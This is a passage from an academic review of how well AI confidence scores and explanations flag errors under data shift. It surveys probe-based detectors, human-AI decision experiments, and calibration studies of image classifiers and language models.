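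The closest successor is probably the method in *TPA* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2025), which detects statements in a chatbot's answers that the retrieved documents do not support. It divides the probability of each word the chatbot writes among seven sources, including the user's question, the documents and the network's stored knowledge. It then averages these shares for each part of speech and gives the averages to tree-based classifiers. For example, a small share from the documents is a warning sign for a noun but would be normal for "the".

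On RAGTruth, a collection of such answers, this method gave an AUC between 0.79 and 0.91 for five models. It beat the best rival method on four and roughly matched it on the fifth. But one of the strongest signals reversed between two sizes of the same model. When the final normalisation step (a rescaling just before the output) contributed a lot to numbers, the answer was more likely to be unsupported in the 7-billion-weight model and less likely in the 13-billion-weight one. So a company that upgraded its model could not keep the old error predictor. The method also needs access to the network's interior, so it cannot be used with models sold only as an online service.

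In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025) tested how well such predictors work when the task changes. They replaced parts of Llama 3.1 8B with components whose activity is easier to interpret. For each step of the model's written reasoning, they drew a graph of which components influenced which, and trained a classifier to detect wrong steps from the graph's properties, such as its density. The table gives the AUC on logical expressions, arithmetic expressions and GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems.

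| Training data | Logic | Arithmetic | Word problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (best score from the model's outputs) | 0.588 | 0.765 | 0.626 |
| Logic | 0.759 | 0.696 | 0.444 |
| Arithmetic | 0.616 | 0.925 | 0.570 |
| Word problems | 0.458 | 0.551 | 0.702 |
| All three | 0.652 | 0.905 | 0.706 |

The graphs beat the output scores on every task when the classifier had been trained on that task. On a new task, they beat the output scores in only one case out of six, and two of the results were worse than guessing. Output scores can rank answers without labels, so they were not fitted to an earlier task.

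Zhao and colleagues used the graphs to find the source of an error, which no score provides. The model had evaluated 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7) as 105 because it multiplied too early. They traced the error to a component associated with multiplication, and when they switched it off, the model gave the right answer, 147. Developers could use explanations this way, but a radiologist could not, and the researchers consider their method too slow for routine checking.

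### Predictors that need no labels from the new data

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, had more success when the data changed by starting from an account of how the model solves a task. To say whether a price lies between two limits, for example, a model has to work out whether the price is above the lower limit and below the upper one. Researchers can locate the network activity that holds these intermediate results. The method copies this activity from a new question into the model's processing of familiar questions. If the model then gives the answer it gave to the new question, it probably reached that answer in its usual way, and the method rates the answer as likely to be right.

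The method had the highest AUC on eight of the ten tested shifts that left the task unchanged, such as rewording the question or adding typing errors. When the currency symbol in the price questions changed, the AUC of the model's confidence was 0.63 at best, compared with 0.86 for the method. The method needs only familiar questions that the model answered correctly, so a manufacturer could prepare it before knowing where the model will run. But someone must already understand the mechanism. On a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, where researchers understood only part of the mechanism, the method did no better than the confidence score on familiar data.

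Probes require much less understanding of the network. A probe is a small classifier that reads the network's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) recorded the activations of six language models after each had read a trivia question but before it answered. They separately averaged the activations for questions the model later answered correctly and for those it got wrong, then scored each new question by where its activations fell along the line between the two averages.

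These scores also predicted errors on questions about cities, people's birth years and Olympic medals, and did so better than the models' stated confidence or a classifier that read only the question. About 160 labelled questions were enough for robust results. But on the word problems of GSM8K, the probes performed close to chance, no matter how many trivia questions they had trained on.

Other tests of probes gave mixed results on new kinds of data. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) reports that probes trained on plain sums kept an accuracy of about 85% on sums inside written reasoning. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) reports that detectors performed close to random outside their training data, even when the new questions had a similar format. A hospital would need its own labelled cases to find out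 which result to expect.

### What the output scores already contain

A written rationale might also reveal errors. *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that correct and incorrect chains of reasoning differ in how their steps connect. But a program may not need to read the reasoning. Liu, Liu and Ran (2026), in *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning*, used only the model's confidence in each successive word. The pattern of confidence over the whole chain, especially near its end, distinguished right from wrong final answers. Weighting several attempts at a problem by a score based on this pattern gave better answers than a majority vote.

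Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, argue that much of what probes find is already in the output scores. They asked a language model with 0.6 billion weights whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half of them did, but the model's raw score for "yes" was always higher than its raw score for "no", so it answered yes every time. A probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.96, and the difference between the two scores separated them with an AUC of 0.89.

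Subtracting one fitted number from the difference raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. In a model with 8 billion weights, the probe had a smaller advantage, with an AUC of 0.989 against 0.980. When models wrote out their own conclusions, ten simple features of the visible text, such as length and format, predicted errors at least as well as the probes.

The tasks were artificial and the models small, and the probe kept some advantage throughout. The objection applies more to Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues, who did not compare their probes with the output probabilities, than to Ye and Durrett, who compared their attributions with the model's probabilities and with features of the text. The fitted threshold was also sensitive to shift. When Villuri and colleagues used it on differently worded prompts, accuracy was between 63% and 83%, depending on how far the new wording had moved the scores.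 The scores still ranked the answers in mostly the same order, but the threshold had to be fitted again.

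## What confidence scores and explanations did for people

A random forest can learn from a few hundred labelled cases which feature attributions tend to go with wrong answers, but a radiologist has to interpret a heat map without that training while she decides about a patient. We therefore can't infer from results for programs whether the map would improve her decisions. Researchers test this by giving people different displays and comparing how often they decide correctly.

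Most of these experiments measure the accuracy of the person alone, the AI alone, and the person with the AI. If people with the AI are more accurate than either alone, researchers call this complementary performance. This standard is demanding because a person who always copies the AI only matches the AI's accuracy.

### Scores and explanations on familiar data

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy asked 72 people to predict whether someone in the 1994 US census earned more than $50,000 a year, using eight attributes such as age, occupation and marital status. After 20 practice cases, each participant judged 40 more, first alone and then with the option of using the model's answer instead. Half also saw a confidence score, worded as the number of times out of 10 the model was right on similar people. The scores were well calibrated because the test cases came from the same collection as the training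 data. The researchers chose equal numbers of cases from each ten-point band of confidence between 50% and 100%, so that participants would see many low-confidence cases.

People who saw confidence scores used the model's answer much more often when its confidence was above 80%, while people without scores used it about equally often at every confidence level. The scores therefore moved people's reliance in the right direction, but the people who saw them made no more accurate final decisions.

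The reason seems to be that people's own judgment was less accurate than the model's. Alone, they were right on 65% of cases, compared with 75% for the model, and they did worse than the model at every level of its confidence, including the lowest. A participant who distrusted the model on a doubtful income case therefore switched to an answer that was, on average, slightly worse, unlike the radiologist in the earlier hospital example, who did better alone on the images that the model handled badly.

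In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues replaced the score with a bar chart of SHAP values for the eight attributes. People who saw the charts used the model's answer about equally often at every level of confidence, as did people who saw neither charts nor scores. The researchers had hoped the charts would make people more cautious in doubtful cases. Only nine people saw the charts, and they were compared with two groups of nine from the first experiment. The result is evidence against a large benefit, but a study of this size could easily miss a moderate one.

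Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, ran a much larger test with 1,626 recruits. They pointed out that in earlier studies where explanations had raised people's accuracy, the AI alone had been more accurate than people using it, so anything that made people follow the AI more often would have looked like an improvement. They therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good: judging whether beer and book reviews were positive or negative, and answering logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions.

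Everyone who worked with the AI saw its answer and its confidence score. For the reviews, the researchers had recalibrated the scores with isotonic regression. About 100 people per task saw only the answer and score. Similar groups also saw explanations. For the reviews, these were highlighted words supporting either the AI's answer or each of the two possible answers. For the LSAT questions, they were short arguments written by one of the researchers.

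On the beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time alone, 89% with the AI's confidence score, and 88% with the score and highlights supporting the AI's answer. People with scores were more accurate than the AI on all three tasks, but adding explanations did not significantly improve their accuracy on any of them. On the beer reviews, given how much accuracy varied from person to person, the highlights are unlikely to improve accuracy by more than about 0.6 percentage points.

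The explanations tended to raise people's accuracy when the AI was right and lower it when the AI was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. In the LSAT task, the researcher had written a supporting argument for every option, so even the AI's mistakes came with a plausible argument. A review usually contains a few positive words to highlight, whatever its overall verdict. Such explanations give people a reason to agree with the AI but little help in judging whether it is right.

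The recalibrated score also left little for explanations to add, because it already flagged most of the AI's mistakes. The AI misjudged 8 of the 50 reviews in each set, and 7 of those were among the 25 on which its confidence was lowest. Someone who followed the AI on the other 25 would be right on 96% of them. If they judged the doubtful 25 alone and were right on 82%, their overall accuracy would be 89%, which is what people who saw the scores achieved on the beer reviews. The match may be partly luck, because doubtful reviews are probably harder for people too. Guo, Ustun and Hullman similarly found that explanations had little left to add when they reanalysed an experiment with product reviews.

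Bansal and colleagues also tried an adaptive display, which highlighted words for both answers only when the AI's confidence was below its median. People agreed with the AI less often on those cases, as intended, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly, even when a person had chosen the highlights.

Every AI display in this experiment included a confidence score, and the scores for the reviews were good. The results therefore apply to explanations added to a repaired score on familiar data. They don't show what explanations do when the score is misleading.

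### What a misleading score does

In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) varied only the AI's confidence score. They asked 126 people to say whether photographs came from New York, Chicago or San Francisco. Participants answered alone, saw the AI's answer and its confidence as a percentage, and then gave a final answer. The AI was a script that was right on 70% of the photographs in every group. Its confidence averaged 60% for one group of 42 people, 70% for another and 80% for the third. Participants judged ten photographs to get used to the AI, without learning the right answers, and then 30 more.

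In a second experiment, another 126 people learned at the start whether their AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident, and received the right answers during the first ten photographs. The table gives the average rise in accuracy from people's first answer to their final one, and the share who recognised that the AI was under- or overconfident.

| AI's average confidence | Rise, no extra help | Noticed the problem | Rise, with disclosure and feedback | Noticed the problem |
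|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 6.5 points | 29% | 7.0 points | 76% |
| 70% (right) | 11.9 points | – | 12.5 points | – |
| 80% (too high) | 7.2 points | 26% | 8.0 points | 74% |

Most people assumed the score was accurate, and a score that was ten points too high or too low reduced the benefit of the AI by about 5 points. People adopted wrong answers more often with the overconfident AI than with the calibrated one (41% compared with 28%), and they rejected right answers more often with the underconfident AI (83% compared with 73%).

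Telling people about the problem did not solve it. Those with the overconfident AI adopted fewer wrong answers once they knew, but they also rejected more right ones, and their accuracy did not improve significantly. They reported trusting both the AI's scores and its predictions less, although the predictions were as accurate as before. An on-screen warning at the second hospital that the model is overconfident there might likewise lead radiologists to discount its answers in general instead of adjusting its confidence score.

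This is the best evidence here that correcting only the level of a score improves decisions. But the AI was simulated, and people could easily judge the photographs themselves instead of relying on it (they were right on 65% alone). Every group also saw a score, so we cannot tell whether a misleading score is worse than none.

Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, reported a larger effect. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. People answered alone, saw a simulated AI's advice labeled as high, medium or low confidence, and could then change their answer. The AI was right on half of the puzzles, while people working alone in a pilot study were right on about 26%. After the advice, people's accuracy rose by 20 points on puzzles with "calibrated" labels and by 2 points on puzzles with "miscalibrated" labels.

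The researchers called individual answers "calibrated," though the term usually applies only to groups of answers. They counted an answer as calibrated if it was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence, and as miscalibrated otherwise. Even a model that is perfectly calibrated in the usual sense sometimes gives a confident wrong answer.

The experiment therefore compared labels that perfectly separated right answers from wrong ones with labels that did the reverse. The two kinds of label differ in discrimination, and temperature scaling cannot turn the second into the first. The 20-point difference shows how much people could gain from nearly ideal discrimination, but it doesn't show what a hospital could expect from recalibration.

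The two kinds of label also appeared on different puzzles, and everyone solved the puzzles in the same order. Some of the gap could come from differences between the puzzles or from how many of the AI's answers were right in each group. Fregosi and colleagues acknowledge the fixed order and the reuse of the same puzzles as limitations.

Among people who were wrong at first, the odds ratio of rejecting right advice to accepting it was 0.54 with the helpful labels and 6.29 with the misleading ones, where 1 means that both were equally common. With the misleading labels, most of these people ignored right answers that came with low confidence.

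People's ratings of the AI's advice would have been a poor guide to which labels were helpful. On a scale from 1 to 4, they rated the advice 2.48 when the AI's confidence was high and 1.87 when it was low. Their ratings differed much less between helpful labels (2.21) and misleading ones (2.09).

### Whether people learn to correct a score

Repairing the confidence score would matter less if people could learn through experience that "90%" means 60% at their hospital. Li and Steyvers (2026) tested this in *Learning to Trust* with 200 people over 50 rounds each. In every round, people saw a one-second animation of coloured dots, then the AI's answer about which colour had the most dots and its confidence in that answer. They judged whether the AI was right and immediately found out if it was. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so the confidence score was the only useful information.

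The AI was right half the time. For three groups, higher confidence meant a greater chance of being right, but the scores could be too high, too low, or centred on 50%. For the fourth group, the scores were reversed, so high confidence meant the AI was probably wrong. The table gives the share of correct judgments.

| AI's scores | First ten rounds | Last ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Centred on 50% | 62% | 86% |
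| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

People shown scores that were too high or too low ended up doing as well as those shown centred scores, but people shown reversed scores had much more difficulty. In that group, 44% of people were right on no more than 60% of rounds 31 to 50, compared with under 15% in each of the other groups.

The researchers modelled what people learned with this formula, in which c is the AI's stated confidence and v is the person's belief that the AI is right:

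log(v ÷ (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c ÷ (1 − c))

Here b is the person's general trust in the AI, and w is how much weight the person gives to its confidence. The equation has the same form as Platt scaling. Platt scaling fits its two numbers at once to a set of labelled cases, whereas people in the model adjust theirs after each answer, in proportion to how surprised they are.

In the group whose scores were too high, b started at 0.62 and w at about 0.55, so people read a stated confidence of 60% as a 70% chance that the AI was right. By the last round, b had fallen to −1.9 and w had risen to about 2.8, so they read the same 60% as a chance of about 32%. People had learned to trust this AI less in general and to pay more attention to differences between its scores.

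This kind of learning could help at the second hospital if a shift has raised or lowered the scores without changing their order, as happened when the classifier from the National Institutes of Health stopped flagging edema in the Stanford X-rays. However, the experiment made learning easy. An ideal observer of these scores could have been right on 97% of the rounds, far more than with the scores of a real X-ray classifier. When a score is only loosely related to being right, users learn less from each answer. People in the experiment also learned the truth after every round, which may not be possible in a hospital, and they had no judgment of their own to weigh against the AI's.

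These differences may explain why the feedback in the city experiment had so little effect. Li and colleagues gave feedback on only ten photographs, and people then had to combine what they learned about the AI with their own impression of each picture. Neither experiment changed the AI partway through, so they do not show whether people would notice a new shift.

### Explanations on shifted data

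In the experiments so far, the AI worked on familiar data or gave scripted answers. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, tested explanations when a real model faced new kinds of cases. They suspected that earlier studies had favoured the AI by testing it on the same kind of data it was trained on, which left people few mistakes to catch.

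They used three datasets. Two cover defendants in the American justice system. The task in ICPSR is to predict whether a defendant will violate the terms of pretrial release, and the task in COMPAS is to predict whether a defendant will reoffend within two years. The third dataset, BIOS, contains short online biographies, and the task is to identify whether the person is a psychologist, physician, surgeon, teacher or professor.

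The researchers created the shift themselves, choosing splits that would produce a large drop in the model's accuracy. For the defendants, they trained the model only on people aged at least 25 (ICPSR) or 26 (COMPAS), then tested it on younger people as well. For the biographies, they trained it on texts of at least 281 characters and tested it on shorter ones as well. This is close to a covariate shift, although they also balanced the answers in the test set. The table gives the accuracy of people without help and of the model on the same cases.

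| | People, familiar | Model, familiar | People, shifted | Model, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICPSR | 60.9% | 68.4% | 55.9% | 55.0% |
| COMPAS | 60.0% | 65.5% | 54.5% | 56.1% |
| BIOS | 63.5% | 84.1% | 68.4% | 76.6% |

For each collection, 1,296 people judged ten familiar and ten shifted cases. They first went through a short training phase. The researchers assigned 216 people to each of six combinations of help during training and help during the real decisions:

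- no AI at all
- highlighted features in training, then no help
- highlighted features in both phases
- interactive explanations in training, then no help
- interactive explanations in training, then highlighted features
- interactive explanations in both phases

With highlighting, the screen showed the model's answer and coloured the features that counted for or against it. With interactive explanations, people could also change a defendant's age or number of arrests, or delete words from a biography, and see whether the model's answer changed. Nobody saw a confidence score, and no group saw the model's answer without an explanation.

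On familiar cases, people in every group and every task were less accurate than the model. On shifted cases, the gap was smaller, mostly because the model was less accurate. In the two defendant tasks, some groups were slightly more accurate than the model, but never significantly. No kind of help significantly changed people's accuracy in these tasks, on familiar or shifted cases.

Even people who noticed that the model was unreliable on the younger defendants had little to gain by overriding it. Both people and the model were right only about 55% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The participants who tried to predict incomes were in much the same position.

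In the biography task, people were more accurate when they saw the model's answer and an explanation, on both familiar and shifted texts. The only exception was one comparison on the shifted texts, between people with no AI and people who had interactive training followed by highlights. The model was more accurate than people in this task, so its answer alone could have produced the gain. Every group that saw the answer also saw an explanation, so we can't separate their effects. On the short biographies, people who saw the answer and explanation also agreed more often with the model's wrong answers.

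In the ICPSR task, people agreed with the model's wrong answers significantly less often on younger defendants, the shifted data, than on older ones. The same drop occurred in the group that had no AI, who never saw the model's answers and so could not have been checking them. Their opinions differed more from the model's mistakes on the younger defendants. Liu and colleagues suggest that people were better at recognising obvious AI mistakes on this group, but the drop is not a sign that explanations made anyone more alert.

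In sessions with the researchers before the main study, fifteen volunteers thought aloud as they worked. They tended to reject the model's answer when the explanation contradicted their intuition. One was puzzled that the model treated a violent offence as a sign that a defendant would keep to the terms of release. The researchers suggest that the pattern may be real, because people facing serious charges have more to lose. An explanation lets people compare the model's reasons with their own knowledge, but this improves the decision only if their knowledge is better, and a volunteer knows far less about pretrial release than a radiologist knows about chest drains.

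The model was also linear, so each feature value had the same weight in every case. Three prior arrests would have the same colour for a 22-year-old as for a 40-year-old, so users would see little in the highlights to indicate that the model had no one so young in its training data. A heat map that moves from the edge of the lung to a drain gives a much clearer sign, but this experiment did not test that kind of explanation.

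In the defendant tasks, people rated interactive explanations as more useful than plain highlights, but their accuracy was no better and they took longer, 12 minutes compared with 7 for the displays without interaction. In the ICPSR task, people with interactive explanations in both phases agreed with wrong answers most often of all six groups. When asked which features had mattered to them, those who had used interactive displays were more likely to name age and type of offence in ICPSR, and race and sex in COMPAS. In ICPSR, they were also less likely to name the three features that best predicted the outcome. The researchers worry that using the interactive displays reinforced people's existing biases.

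### Choosing among language models

Language models can explain an answer in ordinary sentences. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, observed how 23 experienced trivia players used such explanations in a tournament of 24 matches. The players formed nine teams, and each team picked two AI agents per round from a pool of 16. Different developers had built the agents, using models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The question writers had aimed for questions that were hard for both people and AI.

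In one part of the game, a team first agreed on an answer without help. It then saw its two agents' answers, each with a confidence score and a written explanation, and settled on a final answer. The teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time, compared with 59.4% for an agent picked at random and 81.7% for the teams' final answers. Teams would have reached only 77.6% by picking a right agent whenever they had one, so the players also contributed knowledge of their own.

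One of the researchers watched recordings of the matches and noted what the players referred to when they revised an answer. They referred to agreement among the agents in 54.8% of these decisions, their own knowledge in 35.0%, written explanations in 4.4%, and confidence scores in 2.2%. Decisions based on the scores were right only 52.3% of the time. Each developer had produced the scores in their own way, so one agent's 93% was not comparable to another's 87%.

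The players were in effect using a small ensemble, since they could see whether the two agents agreed. When both agents gave the same right answer, teams that had been wrong switched to it 82% of the time. When the agents disagreed and one was right, those teams switched to the right answer 45% of the time. Gor and colleagues report that decisions based on agreement were always right. This is hard to reconcile with their finding that teams gave up a right answer of their own more than 10% of the time when both agents agreed on a wrong one. One would expect such losses when the members of an ensemble share a mistake.

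Agreement between an agent and the team was riskier. When the team's first answer was wrong and one agent agreed with it, the team failed to adopt the other agent's right answer 64.5% of the time. The players may have treated the agreeing agent's answer as independent confirmation, which is the kind of double counting that Amin and colleagues modelled.

The explanations had some influence that the count of stated reasons does not capture. Teams were 12% more likely to abandon a wrong answer when an explanation cited specific clues from the question. One team correctly chose an answer with 80% confidence over one with 95% because the explanation for the first quoted the question. But the features that attracted players were mostly not the ones that went with right answers. Of the 57 features the researchers measured in each explanation, whether it showed an understanding of the question best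 predicted whether the agent was right, with an accuracy of 76%. Players' choices depended more on surface features, such as whether the explanation contained quotations. Among the strongest predictors, only the use of evidence from the question predicted both right answers and players' choices.

In another part of the game, an agent could answer without consulting the team, and the team could switch it off for the rest of the match. The agent's recent accuracy was the best predictor of whether the team would do so. The researchers estimated that eight of the nine teams scored more points than they would have with their agents always on. But in most cases teams switched an agent off too late, usually after it had made damaging mistakes.

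These players were experts who cared about winning, and they learned the right answers as they went, which makes the study more realistic than most. But nobody varied the explanations or scores at random. Explanations that cite clues may accompany better answers or easier questions, so the 12% is not necessarily an effect of the explanations. The teams also never saw recalibrated scores, so we don't know whether recalibration would have made the explanations less useful.

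### Repaired scores and explanations together

None of the experiments above tested whether explanations still help under shift once the score is good. That test would need shifted data and four displays: the raw score, the recalibrated score, and each of these with an explanation. Bansal and colleagues added explanations to good scores on familiar data, Li and colleagues compared good and bad scores without explanations, and Liu and colleagues used explanations on shifted data without any scores.

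The results suggest that replacing the raw score with a recalibrated one would help if people can make good use of the correction. In the city experiment, a ten-point error in the score lowered accuracy by about 5 points, and people alone were nearly as good as the AI. In the income experiment, where people were worse than the model at every level of confidence, even a well-calibrated score didn't help.

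The more worrying case is an explanation that mainly makes people agree with the AI. Its net effect depends on how often the AI is right:

net effect = (AI's accuracy × gain when it is right) − (AI's error rate × loss when it is wrong)

Suppose an explanation raises people's accuracy by 1 point on cases the AI gets right and lowers it by 5 points on cases it gets wrong. If the AI is right 84% of the time, as with the reviews, the net effect is 0.84 × 1 − 0.16 × 5 = 0.04 points, so the explanation seems harmless. If a shift lowers the AI's accuracy to 60%, the net effect is 0.60 × 1 − 0.40 × 5 = −1.4 points. The same explanation could therefore pass a test at the first hospital and do harm at the second.

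This calculation assumes that people react to explanations the same way on shifted cases as on familiar ones. They might not if the shift makes an explanation look wrong, as when the bright spot on a heat map falls on a chest drain. Explanations could then help people when the AI is wrong, instead of hurting them. These experiments don't test this well, because their explanations either supported whatever answer the AI gave or looked much the same on familiar and unfamiliar cases.

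An experiment with all four displays would have to be large. In the beer reviews, people's accuracy varied by about 6 points within a group. With 100 people per display, as in that study, one could measure how much the benefit of explanations differs between raw and recalibrated scores only to within about 2.4 points. Measuring it to within 1 point would take more than 500 people per display, or over 2,000 in total, which is feasible with online volunteers but hardly with radiologists.

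## Whether explanations help only because uncertainty estimates are poor

Until someone tests repaired scores and explanations together on changed data, one can still argue that explanations would add nothing to a good score, and that their value is therefore temporary:

1. When the data change, explanations help people by exposing confidence that the model has not earned.
2. Developers can repair the confidence, so that the score itself warns people about doubtful answers.
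3. Someone who already has this warning gains nothing from a second one.

If all three are true, the value of explanations under shift should fade as the repairs improve.

If explanations work by exposing a model's unjustified confidence, they should help most where its confidence score is most misleading, but there is little evidence that they do. Liu and colleagues showed people explanations of a real model's answers on shifted data, without any scores, and the explanations did not make people's judgments of defendants more accurate. The premise that explanations help rests mostly on examples such as the heat map that highlights a chest drain, so the benefit may be smaller than the argument assumes.

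If explanations help only because uncertainty estimates are poor, they should add little to a good confidence score. Bansal and colleagues found that highlighted words did add little to recalibrated scores on familiar data. Ye and Durrett also used attributions to produce a better score without anyone having to interpret them, so a score can convey at least part of the warning an explanation gives.

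If developers can repair confidence, the gap between confidence and accuracy on changed data should be shrinking as models and methods improve. Researchers have collected a good deal of evidence on this since 2025.

### Newer image models start out too cautious

*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three older image classifiers (ResNet, Vision Transformer and Swin Transformer) with three newer ones (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA) on ImageNet photographs. On familiar photographs, the newer models were more accurate but worse calibrated. ConvNeXt had an accuracy of 86.2% and an ECE of 0.094, while the Vision Transformer had an accuracy of 81.8% and an ECE of 0.038. The newer models were underconfident, unlike the overconfident networks of earlier studies. Temperature scaling largely corrected this, reducing ConvNeXt's ECE to 0.016, and it also reduced the Vision Transformer's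 to 0.021.

They then distorted the photographs in 19 ways at five levels of severity. The older models' ECE rose with each level, as in earlier studies. The newer models' ECE fell, even though their accuracy fell too. Distortion raised confidence relative to accuracy in both groups, but the newer models had started out underconfident, so their confidence moved closer to their accuracy.

Real shifts gave a similar result. On ImageNet-V2, a newer set of photographs that other researchers collected with the original procedure, ECE fell by 0.022 to 0.037 for the newer models and rose by 0.016 to 0.051 for the older ones. On ImageNet-A, a much harder set, the newer models' ECE barely changed while the older models' became far worse. That comparison is less fair because ImageNet-A consists of photographs that ResNet-50, one of the older models, misclassifies.

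Temperature scaling improved the newer models' calibration under mild distortion but could worsen it under severe distortion. It raised EVA's ECE by 0.018 at the fourth distortion level and by 0.034 at the fifth. A hypothetical classifier with two possible answers shows how this can happen. It is underconfident at the first hospital, so developers fit a temperature of 0.67, which raises its confidence.

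| | Accuracy | Original confidence | Confidence after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hospital | 86% | 77% | 86% |
| Second hospital | 70% | 72% | 80% |

At the second hospital, the original score is off by 2 points and the recalibrated one by 10, because temperature scaling removed the underconfidence that would have offset most of the shift's effect. Recalibration did help the older ResNet and Vision Transformer on both real shifts, but the newer models still had a lower ECE than the older ones after recalibration, including under severe shifts.

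The results for medical images are less favourable. Hekler and colleagues adapted four of the designs to breast ultrasound, skin lesions, retinal scans and children's chest X-rays. Recalibration worked about as well on the skin images as on ordinary photographs, but less well on the other three. When they distorted the skin images, ECE again rose along with the error rate for every design, including ConvNeXt and BEiT. They conclude that the newer models were robust on ImageNet because of their training, particularly pretraining on huge numbers of similar photographs. Hospitals rarely have such large collections of the kinds of images they use.

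The gap has narrowed for ordinary photographs, and part of the improvement is real, since the newer models' confidence moved less when the data changed. The rest came from two errors cancelling, and whether they cancel depends on the size of the shift. A lower ECE also does not show that the score is better at separating correct predictions from wrong ones, as it would have to be to replace a heat map.

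### Language models across generations

Researchers usually get a language model's confidence by asking it to state a number with its answer. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) put 200 multiple-choice questions to 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Some had answers the models could hardly know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Guessing among the four options and always stating 25% confidence would give a Brier score of 0.1875.

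Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, each with a Brier score of 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. But five of the 15 models did worse than the imaginary guesser, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (0.367), was among the newest. Larger models consistently beat smaller ones of the same generation, so size predicted a model's score better than release date did. The Brier score also depends on accuracy, so these differences don't reflect calibration alone.

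The same problem affects the results on *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions. In figures Scale AI published in February 2026, the three leading models had a calibration error of 46 to 50 points, compared with 83 for Llama 4 Maverick. This measure resembles ECE but gives more weight to large gaps between confidence and accuracy. Llama 4 Maverick was right on about 6% of the questions and the best model on about 46%. A model that stated 90% confidence on every question would have an error of 84 points at the lower accuracy and 44 at the higher, so greater accuracy alone could explain most of the difference.

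Some of the remaining error comes from faulty exam items. *HLE-Verified* (2026) reports that correcting them reduced Gemini 3 Pro's calibration error from 56 to 49 points, because some confident answers that had been marked wrong were right.

Difficulty also matters. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models released in 2024 and 2025. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. In one task, they guessed a person's age at death and stated the chance that the guess was close enough. The researchers calculated the true chance from American life tables.

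| How close the guess had to be | Average stated confidence | True chance |
|---|---|---|
| Within 1 year | 34.2% | 9.6% |
| Within 20 years | 80.5% | 92.0% |

The models' confidence changed too little with difficulty, so they were overconfident on the hardest questions and underconfident on the easiest, as people tend to be. If the data shifted toward harder questions, a model that looked well calibrated on an easier mixture would therefore tend to become overconfident.

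A badly miscalibrated model may still rank its chances usefully. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a model estimated its chance of settling each of 87 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics. Its estimates averaged 61.7%, but it settled only 9 conjectures (10.3%). It settled 3 of the 8 conjectures it rated between 80% and 89%, but only 2 of the 42 it rated between 50% and 59%. The estimates had an AUC of 0.714, and recalibration could use this ranking if someone had enough solved cases to fit it.

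Models available at the same time can also misjudge their confidence in opposite directions. In *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), several models tried to name the author of a text. The Claude models were underconfident, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash stated an average confidence of 43% and was right 5% of the time. A person who had learned to discount DeepSeek's confidence would have to unlearn that habit when switching to Claude.

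Confident mistakes remain common in some tests of recent models. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) examined 167 wrong answers by models from six companies in a question-answering test where the relevant evidence was hard to find. The models stated a confidence of at least 80 out of 100 for 72% of these answers, so a filter that withheld answers below 80 would have let most of the mistakes through. They stated a confidence below 50 for only 9%.

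### How training changes a language model's confidence

Reasoning models write out a long chain of steps before answering, which seems to improve their confidence estimates. Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, compared six reasoning models with ordinary versions of the same underlying models on six sets of questions. The reasoning models did better on every calibration measure in 33 of 36 comparisons. One of them, GLM-Z1, was 7 points less accurate than its ordinary counterpart on a set of factual questions, but its ECE was lower (0.209 against 0.246) and its AUC higher (0.721 against 0.643). Higher accuracy alone therefore doesn't explain the improvement.

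The count of 33 may be somewhat too high, because two of the six reasoning models have identical figures throughout the main results, which looks like a copying error. All the reasoning models still had an ECE of about 0.2 or more on those factual questions.

But the training that produces such models can raise their confidence too far. A common method, reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, gives the model credit only when its final answer is right. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained the language model Qwen3-8B this way, and its average confidence on competition maths problems rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. The part of the calibration error due to overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362. They show that the reward is highest when the model puts all its probability on a single correct chain of steps, so nothing in the training preserves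 its uncertainty.

Their remedy is to reward reasoning and confidence separately. The model states its confidence after it has finished reasoning, and the reward for the stated confidence depends partly on how often the model is right over several attempts at the same problem. On five sets of maths problems, this reduced ECE from the original model's 0.435 to 0.128, and accuracy improved about as much as with the usual training.

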